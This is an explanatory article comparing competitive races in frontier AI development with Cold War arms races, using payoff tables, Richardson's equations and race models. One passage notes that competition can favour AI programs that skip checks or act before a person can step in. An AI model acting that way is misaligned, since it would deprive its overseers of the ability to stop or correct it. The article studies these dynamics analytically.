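# Competition and unsafe acceleration in AI, compared with the Cold War arms race

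## What does it mean to say that competition makes AI development unsafe?

Several companies and governments are developing artificial intelligence at the same time, and none of them can set the pace or the rules alone. Many researchers think this rivalry is dangerous in itself. They argue that each developer makes its systems more capable faster than anyone can make them safe, because it fears what will happen if a rival builds more capable systems first, and that this can happen even when all of them would prefer to go slower. Unsafe acceleration, in this sense, means raising capability faster than the developer would think prudent if it had no rival. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure".

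The argument is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers cannot yet do this reliably. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building more capable AI, raises the stakes of a race because research speeds up as the models improve, and a small lead might widen instead of closing.

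Competition does not have to make AI development unsafe, because companies also compete for customers who want products that don't fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. In a race to the bottom, each actor lowers a standard because others have lowered theirs or may do so. Rivals can also race to the top, copying a stricter practice because it wins staff, customers or trust.

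### States, companies and AI systems

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as AI developers or "state-like actors" rushing out systems for strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk of releasing unsafe ones. The definition groups the two together, but a state and a company give up different things when they rush, and AI systems can also compete with one another.

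For a state, capability means military and economic power. Safety means the testing, certification and chains of command that keep a weapon or an intelligence tool from failing in use. A state trades safety for capability when it fields a system before its own testers are satisfied. The US Department of War (2026) came close to announcing such a trade in a January memorandum on AI strategy. The secretary told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. He clearly preferred speed, though the memorandum doesn't define alignment and may not use the word in its technical sense.

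Safety mostly takes time and money. A company has to test a system before release, research how it might fail, and be willing to delay or drop a product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that some safety measures have lasting drawbacks. A speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but also slower. A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

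When AI systems compete, the rivals are programs, such as trading algorithms or AI agents that pursue goals with little human oversight. Competition can favor unsafe programs even if none has winning as a goal. If owners keep the programs that earn the most and discard the rest, a program that skips a check, or acts before a person can step in, has a better chance of staying in use. Safety at this level means limiting what a program may do and how fast, and making sure a person can stop it. Askell and colleagues mention flash crashes, sudden market collapses that algorithms cause by trading faster than people can follow. These crashes show that programs can act too fast for people to supervise, but they don't show whether competition led to that speed.

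The levels of competition interact, since a government can press its companies to move faster and a company can point to a foreign rival when it resists regulation. Still, using evidence about one level to draw conclusions about another requires an argument that it applies there.

### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who had never bought the car and could not punish its maker by buying a different one. Similarly, when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim bears the harm and the developer may bear almost none of it. A company that pays only part of the cost of an accident will tend to spend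 too little on preventing it.

A company with no competitors would also neglect pedestrians unless the law made it pay, so an externality alone is not evidence that competition makes anything unsafe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two effects of rivalry. The first, which Gan calls the hazard externality, arises when a catastrophe would ruin competing companies together. If there are three equal companies, each counts only a third of the joint loss that its own speed makes more likely, whereas a single merged company would count all of it (though still not the losses of everyone else). The second effect comes from the contest for the prize. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning, which makes speed worth more even to a company that takes the whole danger into account.

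### Two tables

The usual way to make the claim precise is with a simple game. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, they tie and earn 3 each. If both are fast, they still tie, but their systems are more dangerous and they earn 1 each. If only one is fast, it takes the market and earns 4, while the careful one earns 0. In each cell of the payoff table, A's payoff comes first.

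| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to be careful, A scores 4 by going fast instead of 3 by being careful. If A expects B to go fast, A scores 1 by going fast instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because going fast gets A exactly one point more on average, however likely A thinks B is to be careful.

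The 4 in that table is based on the assumption that a developer who wins by rushing gets to enjoy the win. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this, which is that a developer who rushes to advanced AI faces the same risk of losing control as everyone else. If that danger takes two points off the reward for going fast alone, the 4 becomes a 2.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
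| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by being careful if B is careful (3 against 2), and by being fast if B is fast (1 against 0). There are two stable outcomes, one where both sides are careful and one where both are fast, because in each neither side gains by changing course alone. Both sides prefer the careful one. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own.

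What A needs in the second table is confidence in B. Askell and colleagues write the condition in general form. Let *p* be the chance A gives to B being careful. Care is the better choice when

*p* × (both careful) + (1 − *p*) × (careful alone) > *p* × (fast alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both fast).

With the numbers above, this becomes 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses nearly the same table for a race between states, but values mutual restraint at 10 instead of 3. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. An agreement in the first table needs penalties heavy enough to change the payoffs, because each party gains by cheating, while an agreement in the second mainly needs verification, a way for each party to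 check that the other is keeping its word.

### Which table does AI resemble?

This is the main theoretical dispute about AI races, and one model can produce both answers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, each choosing between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both incur a shared loss *c*.

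Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from ½ to 1 − *x*, so it is worth (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The first table applies when this gain exceeds *c*, and the second when *c* is larger. If first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance against a fast one, then accelerating alone is worth 2. Any shared harm above 2 would make mutual care stable. Mutual acceleration stays stable however large *c* becomes, because a country whose rival has already accelerated suffers *c* whatever it does. This last result depends on the assumption, which Abraham and colleagues point out, that one reckless country creates all of the danger and a second adds none.

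Katzke and Futerman put a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything) in the second table. They argue that the reason to race for it, its potential to overpower any army, would also make losing control of it fatal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest, partly because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Root (2026) is more guarded in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, writing that adding shared existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

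The opposing view is common among people who want to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race, since a country months behind might stay behind for good. Another writer, Hunter Ash, argues that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post of August 2026, quotes both and responds with a calculation. If mutual restraint counts as zero and disaster is *k* times as bad as victory is good, building alone is worse than mutual restraint once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). Ash's 50% is right if *k* is 1, but the threshold falls to 10% if *k* is 9.

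The harm of coming second does not appear in that formula, and the post treats this as an answer to people who fear losing. It is only a partial answer, because the worse a country thinks losing would be, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. With *k* still at nine and a 20% chance of disaster, the post's own payoffs imply that a country that thinks losing is as bad as winning is good needs to be about 44% sure. A country that thinks losing is as bad as the disaster itself needs to be 80% sure. The payoffs also cover only national interests and leave out what leaders might gain personally. One commenter pointed out that for an individual leader, winning might mean escaping death from old age.

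Both tables assume that the rivals would rather all be careful than all be fast, but this assumption can fail too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1. Without the risk of disaster, both players would be better off racing. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual care is better only when the accumulated risk exceeds about 13%. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is below such a threshold will see healthy competition rather than a dilemma.

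### Three tests of causation

Suppose a company releases a model after too little testing and the model does harm. Competition may be the cause. The company may also have misjudged the risk, or cared too little about people who were not its customers. Three questions help to tell these apart:

- Did the actor take a risk it would have refused without a rival?
- Did it respond to the rival's moves?
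- Did it grow more careful when its lead grew?

The question about refusal matters most and is the hardest to answer, because outside a laboratory experiment nobody can rerun events without the rival. The best evidence is usually a standard that the actor set for itself before the rival appeared, or a record of what its staff advised.

A response to a competitor can show up in timing, such as when a company moves up a launch date after a competitor's announcement. Timing can also mislead, because two companies may speed up in the same month only because chips got cheaper. Actors also respond to what they believe about a rival, and hurrying because of a false belief affects safety in the same way as hurrying because of a true one.

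If fear of being overtaken drives a company's risk-taking, a longer lead should reduce it, and Askell and colleagues expect close competitors to make the problem worse. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities can exceed what safety research can handle. In one equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance past that threshold and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that, under some conditions, the leading state pauses while the one behind cuts corners. So a company that keeps taking risks with a comfortable lead probably has some other motive. However, it may not know how long its lead is, and Roussel and colleagues note that a front-runner confident of success may choose to keep racing.

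### Why the Cold War is the usual comparison

The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades in what theorists call a security dilemma, where the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure. They also signed arms control agreements while they were still enemies, and Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control as a precedent for restraint in AI. The theory has roots in the same period, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, the American research organisation that also published Abraham and colleagues' model. Advocates of racing invoke the earlier wartime project that built the first atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman cite a US commission on China, which recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

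Nuclear weapons fit both tables, depending on whether the choice is to build them or to fire them. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, building them is a prisoner's dilemma. A side loses 1 point by building a bomb but can then take 2 from an unarmed rival, so both sides build, neither can take anything, and each ends up 1 point worse off. Firing is closer to the stag hunt. Each side keeps enough weapons to retaliate, and neither wants to strike if it is sure that the other won't. This is deterrence, which prevents an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Ash objects to the whole comparison on the grounds that AI has no such second stage. A state can build a bomb without firing it, but building a superintelligence already amounts to using it, and a rival that has held back then has nothing to retaliate with.

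## How does theory explain arms races between states?

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, each side chooses once. Governments set military budgets every year, partly in response to what a rival spent the year before, so a theory of arms races also has to explain whether spending levels off or keeps rising. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to write equations for how rivals respond to each other's spending while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the equations' place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics.

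### Richardson's equations

Suppose that countries A and B have *x* and *y* units of arms at time *t*. Richardson wrote the rate at which each side's arms grow as

*dx*/*dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy*/*dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The coefficient *k* measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and *l* how strongly B reacts to A's. Richardson called *a* and *b* "fatigue". The more arms a country already has, the more their cost slows further growth. The constants *g* and *h* stand for "grievance", which covers whatever would make a country arm even if neither side had any weapons, such as a claim to lost territory, and is negative for a contented country.

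Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which means that *ax* = *ky* + *g* and *by* = *lx* + *h*. Solving these together gives the equilibrium:

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*).

Whether the countries return to this point after a disturbance depends on how strongly they react to each other. If A acquires and keeps one extra unit of arms, the level at which B would stop rises by *l*/*b*. Each unit B adds then raises the level at which A would stop by *k*/*a*, so A's extra unit raises A's own stopping level by *kl*/*ab*. If this is less than one, each round is smaller than the last and the race dies out, but if it is more than one, each round is larger. The condition for stability is therefore *ab* > *kl*.

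The formal derivation gives the same result. Deviations from equilibrium change over time like *e*^(λ*t*), where λ² + (*a* + *b*)λ + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0. The two solutions for λ are real, with sum −(*a* + *b*) and product *ab* − *kl*. Both are therefore negative, and deviations shrink, exactly when *ab* > *kl*.

If two identical countries have a reaction of 0.5, a fatigue of 1 and a grievance of 10, and start with equal arms, each equation reduces to *dx*/*dt* = 10 − 0.5*x* and both countries settle at 20 units. They would settle at 10 if they ignored each other (*k* = 0), so the rivalry doubles their arms, but the buildup still stops. If the reaction is 1.2 instead, with everything else unchanged, the equation becomes *dx*/*dt* = 10 + 0.2*x*. This is positive at every level of arms, so both countries keep arming without limit. Each adds arms at a rate of 14 units a year when it has 20 units,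 and 30 a year when it has 100.

Making the model more realistic can make it unstable. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair is stable. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a lag in decision-making to an extended version of the model. Once the lag passes a critical length, the equilibrium breaks down, leading to either a chronic arms race or a "powder keg", depending on the model's other terms.

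Richardson's equations can produce runaway growth in arms, but they don't include a decision to attack. Richardson suggested that such growth could lead to war, though Smith points out that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead. Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he didn't think people were bound to follow them.

### Why a state that wants only safety might still race

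The equations don't explain why a country with no wish to attack anyone would react to its rival's arms. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the standard answer, which is that arms acquired for defense can also threaten others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be meant for use against Britain. Jervis agrees that the German navy was aimed at Britain, but thinks the British often overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade were to the Royal Navy.

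The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't see it. A government that thinks its own peaceful aims are obvious will conclude that anyone who objects to its arms must be planning an attack. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing in which Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, agreed that a nation had no cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was contemplating aggression. If the other side reasons the same way, the result is what's known as the spiral model, in which each side takes the other's precautions as proof of hostility and arms further. Scholars disagree about how much the spiral depends on error. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the dilemma as the spiral's "rational foundation", which implies that sensible governments can get caught in one, while course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral" only for conflicts that feed on misperception.

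Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables, the first of which is whether attack or defense has the advantage. If a dollar spent on defense offsets more than a dollar spent on attacking forces, a state can answer its rival's buildup with a smaller one, the rival's next buildup will be smaller still, and the race dies out. In Richardson's model, this corresponds to low values of *k* and *l*.

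The other variable is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A land-based nuclear missile can either destroy the other side's missiles or retaliate against its cities, so each new one alarms the other side whatever its owner intends. Jervis argued that missiles on submarines were different, because they couldn't be used against other submarines and were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. He concluded that each side could build as many as it wanted without giving the other a military reason to follow. He conceded that the distinction doesn't hold if leaders believe a larger arsenal brings political influence, or that they could fight a limited nuclear war.

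Together the two variables give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell weapons apart** | Arms races are likely, and both sides have reasons to strike first | The dilemma remains, but states can often find policies that suit both |
| **States can tell weapons apart** | There is no dilemma, but aggression is possible; offensive weapons give warning of it | States have little reason to race or to attack |

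Jervis puts most periods of history in the top right and Europe before 1914 close to the top left, and he is not surprised that Richardson's theory fits those prewar years well. But European leaders had failed to see that trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. If they had understood this, Jervis argues, Europe would have been in the bottom right. States therefore act on their leaders' beliefs about weapons, which may be wrong.

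A greater advantage for the attacker may not always leave states worse off. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They find that states' welfare is highest when defense is strongest, falls as the advantage shifts toward the attacker, and then rises again as it shifts further.

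### When restraint is the danger

If fear drives a rival's arming, reassurance should slow it. The deterrence model implies the opposite policy, because it assumes the rival wants to expand and will see restraint as weakness. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, both models attribute war to misperception. In the spiral model, a government threatens a frightened state, expecting it to back down, while in the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to an aggressor, expecting them to satisfy it.

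Jervis, who did much to develop the spiral model, gives British policy toward Hitler as an example of the second mistake. The British were inclined to think Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they believed the First World War had started. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, makes the same distinction between "greedy" and "insecure" states. The standard prescription is to deter a greedy state, but a government facing an insecure one also has to consider that its own military measures may be part of the problem.

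A rival's response to a concession is the best evidence of whether it is insecure or greedy. An insecure state should relax, while a greedy one should ask for more. But a government has to choose its policy before it has this evidence, and misjudging the rival is harmful in either direction. Jervis suggests breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see how the other behaves while little is at stake.

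Arming against an aggressor doesn't always prevent war either. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes how Germany's rivals sped up their arms programs after the Munich agreement of 1938. By 1939, Hitler accepted that the race had turned against him, and he gambled on war. A defender of deterrence could answer that the buildup came too late. Still, the case shows that a state losing an arms race may attack because it expects to be weaker later.

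### Arming from within

Another explanation is that states arm mainly for domestic reasons. *The Arms Race* presents this view alongside the action-reaction account and describes pressure groups as the drivers of armament. On this view, the armed forces seldom or never get enough weapons, and the arms industry pursues its own interests. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, thought that research into the histories of particular weapons had made the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false".

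Military spending tends to persist from one year to the next. *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures* (Yesilyurt and Elhorst, 2017) cites two earlier studies that estimated how far a country's military spending, as a share of GDP, depends on the previous year's figure. The coefficients ranged from about 0.7 to 0.997, so roughly 70% to nearly all of any departure from the usual level carries over into the next year. Bureaucracies defending last year's budget could explain this persistence, but so could a rivalry that lasts for decades, since the threat, and therefore the budget it calls for, would change little from year to year.

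These explanations are compatible. Jervis writes that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes it especially hard for peaceful states to cooperate. In Richardson's equations, domestic pressure could appear as a larger *g*, which would raise the other country's arms as well.

### Do states react to each other's spending?

Steady growth in two countries' military spending doesn't show that they are reacting to each other. Richardson took the rapid rise in European military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for his model, but as Smith explains, two countries that each armed for purely internal reasons could produce the same curve, and so could two countries reacting to a third. Unexpected changes in spending are better evidence. If one side suddenly cuts or raises its spending, a rival that is reacting to it should follow after a delay, while a rival arming for purely domestic reasons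 should carry on as before. Even this test can miss a reaction to an imagined threat, such as the "missile gap" that Americans feared in the late 1950s.

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) reports that world military spending rose through the Cold War and fell from the early 1990s until 2001. A purely domestic explanation has trouble accounting for the fall, because the interests that wanted weapons remained after the rivalry ended. But the fall is weak evidence that states arm in reaction to each other, because the collapse of the Soviet economy would have forced cuts anyway.

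Statistical tests on pairs of rivals have mostly failed to support Richardson's model. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly proposed as arms races and found that in most of them the two sides' spending was independent. Smith reports that most surveys of such tests find only limited evidence of a stable pattern of reaction. India and Pakistan appeared to follow such a pattern from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. These results don't rule out reaction, because the estimates are sensitive to choices as minor as the exchange rate, and spending is a poor measure of military capability. That sensitivity also means that a researcher who wants to find an arms race can keep adjusting the model until one appears.

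Comparisons across many countries find more evidence that states react to each other's military spending. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Military expenditure*, use global data for 1960 to 1999 and estimate that an initial increase by one country more than doubles, both at home and in the neighboring country, once each has responded to the other. Yesilyurt and Elhorst cover 144 countries from 1993 to 2007 and find that a country's military share of GDP depends primarily on what other countries spend. Goldsmith, in *Arms racing in 'space'*, also finds much firmer evidence of arms racing once the analysis takes location into account. However, *Alliances as Contiguity in Spatial Models of Military Expenditures* points out that a country may match its neighbor's spending out of cooperation as well as conflict. This evidence makes it hard to defend either Senghaas's view that reaction is largely a myth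 or Richardson's fixed coefficients.

### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 disputes between states in an arms race had ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 disputes without one. Critics objected to how he had measured arms races and to his splitting the two world wars into many separate disputes, which supplied most of the cases. When Paul Diehl redid the analysis in 1983, 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race had ended in war, compared with 9 of 73 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

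Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested competing measures of arms races on competing sets of disputes and found a positive link between arms races and escalation every time. In one of these tests, 26% of disputes with an arms race became wars, compared with 8% of the rest. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* extends the work to minor powers. Mutual buildups made escalation more likely in disputes between two major powers or two minor powers, but not in disputes between a major power and a minor one.

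All of these studies sample only disputes that had already broken out. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, object that such a sample can't be used to separate the escalating effect of arms races from their deterrent effect. If a buildup frightens a rival into leaving an issue alone, no dispute occurs and the case is missing from the sample.

Benmelech and Monteiro avoid this problem by following 161 countries over 75 years, in war and peace. They find no rise in conflict in the years just after an increase in military spending, and a small fall later. A 12% increase is associated with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years afterward. They think the true effect is at least this favorable, because countries also arm when they expect a war, which would make spending look more dangerous than it is. But most of the conflicts in their data are civil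 wars, and the fall is concentrated in those. For pairs of countries, they find no significant effect on direct fighting, and a reduction only when they also count indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies. Higher spending was also associated with less conflict in democracies but slightly more in autocracies.

These findings are compatible with Sample's, because a country's military budget can rise without an arms race, and arms might make disputes rarer but the remaining ones more dangerous. States that expect to fight have good reason to arm first, so neither kind of study shows that the arms caused the wars.

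In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) calls an arms race rational if building up arms was the state's best available policy in its circumstances, even if the buildup helped provoke a war. A race is suboptimal if the buildup did not suit those circumstances, for instance because a military service or an industry had pushed for it. Glaser argues that suboptimal races make war unnecessarily likely. Because "rational" here means best for one state, two states can both act rationally and still be caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

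### Quantity and care

These theories explain how much states arm and how likely they are to fight, but they explain little about how carefully states build their weapons. Richardson's *x* can stand for money, warships or warheads. A country could add warheads faster by paying for another factory or by skipping half of the tests, and the equations don't distinguish between the two. Jervis's variables help explain why a state wants more missiles, but not whether one might go off by accident. In the symmetric example, rivalry takes each country from 10 units of arms to 20, but the model doesn't determine whether the extra 10 are as safe as the first. To include safety, a model has to let each side choose its level of safety as well as its level of arms.

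## When do models of technology races predict that safety is cut?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of a race in which each side chooses its own level of safety. Later authors have changed its assumptions, and some of the changes reverse its conclusions.

### Choosing how careful to be

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

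A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. A team without rivals would choose complete safety, so any lower level of safety counts as unsafe acceleration.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. A team's safety level is also its chance of success, so winning this way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will therefore cut its safety to win only if

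*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1.

With enmity at 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader tried a level of 0.3, the follower could win with a level just under 0.2. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.2, compared with 0.15 if it let the leader win. With a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. In both cases the more capable team wins, as it would have if both teams had taken every precaution, so the rivalry changes only how dangerous the winning AI is.

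### More teams, more enmity, more information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means that differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skipping precautions. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
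|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/μ. It loses ε/*n*, because its extra carelessness matters only if it wins. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). Safety therefore falls as enmity rises, because winning becomes more valuable, and as the number of teams rises, because each team is less likely to face the consequences of its own carelessness.

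Information raises the risk in this table because teams that know they are nearly level cut safety sharply. But it can also lower the risk: if μ and enmity are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when two teams know each other's capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner among more teams is less likely to be weak.

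Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the first column, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. It is probably closer to the last column today, because companies can compare their released models on public benchmarks.

### When shortcuts spread by imitation

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues use an evolutionary model in which developers copy what works for others instead of calculating the best reply to a rival. Reaching AI supremacy in some field takes *W* rounds of development. A SAFE developer loses *c* from its payoff and moves at speed 1, while an UNSAFE developer avoids this loss and moves at a faster speed *s*. If the UNSAFE developer's shortcuts go wrong, only that developer suffers.

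A simplified case shows when shortcuts spread. Suppose that UNSAFE developers move twice as fast as SAFE ones but each risks losing everything with probability *p*, and that the prize is so large that the cost of safety hardly matters. If the whole prize, earned over *W* rounds, is worth 1, two SAFE developers earn ½ each on average. Two UNSAFE developers finish in half the time, so each earns an average of 1 − *p* over the same number of rounds. They do better than the SAFE pair if *p* is below 50%.

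When the two types meet, the UNSAFE developer earns 2(1 − *p*) and the SAFE one earns nothing. In a population split evenly between them, SAFE developers average ¼ and UNSAFE ones average 1.5(1 − *p*), so shortcuts spread when *p* is below about 83%. For any speed *s*, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When the risk of failure is between 50% and 83%, developers race to the bottom, copying each other's shortcuts even though they would all earn more if everyone were SAFE. Below 50%, the shortcuts also spread, but developers gain from them, and a regulator who forced everyone to be SAFE would only slow down a worthwhile technology. This conclusion depends on the careless developer bearing all of the risk. If failures also hurt bystanders, speed would become harmful to society at a lower risk of failure.

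Developers also have less incentive to be SAFE when the finish is many rounds away, because each round brings them only a small part of the prize to set against the cost of safety.

### Racing for something that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

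Racing can be rational even for a firm that expects to be worse off if it wins, because dropping out doesn't protect it from a disaster caused by a rival. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Suppose that AGI, whoever builds it, has a 50% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 20, and that otherwise the winner gains 10 and the others gain nothing. A firm's average payoff is then −5 if it wins and −10 if a rival wins, so it would still rather win.

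A larger disaster needn't change this, and it didn't in Abraham and colleagues' model of two countries. If the disaster would reduce the firm's payoff by 200, winning is worth −95 and losing −100, so the firm still prefers winning by 5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a similar result for the race to AGI. Investors usually gain by delaying a costly, irreversible project that might fail. In the race, the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting, so players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe is.

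The arithmetic again depends on one firm's restraint making a disaster no less likely. If restraint changes the odds at all, the size of the disaster matters. Suppose dropping out lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 40%, perhaps because the remaining firms feel less hurried. If a disaster means a loss of 20, the firm's expected payoff is −8 if it drops out and −5 if it races and wins, so racing can still make sense. If the loss is 200, the expected payoff is −80 if it drops out and −95 even if it races and wins.

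Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down as well. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. Limits on computing power are less reliable. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. A limit could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous, because the firms would have less to spend on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager had earlier studied the price of computing power and subsidies for safety in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023).

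### How much of the pressure comes from the contest?

Gan tries to quantify three reasons to hurry: the hazard externality, the contest for the prize, and firms' preference for earning profits sooner. The model covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

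Delay has a benefit, because safety research continues in the meantime and makes every later stage less dangerous. It also has a cost, because the world spends more months exposed to models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month the "value of a month". A lab accepts the delay only if this value exceeds a hurdle:

*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate and *N* is the number of labs. The second term is the hazard externality, which grows with the number of labs because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger. The last term is the contest, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

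Gan's main example has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. The three terms are then 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%, so a lab will wait another month only if doing so reduces the danger by about 8.3%. If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, the required reduction would be only 0.25%, because all of the danger would count and no lab could get ahead by hurrying.

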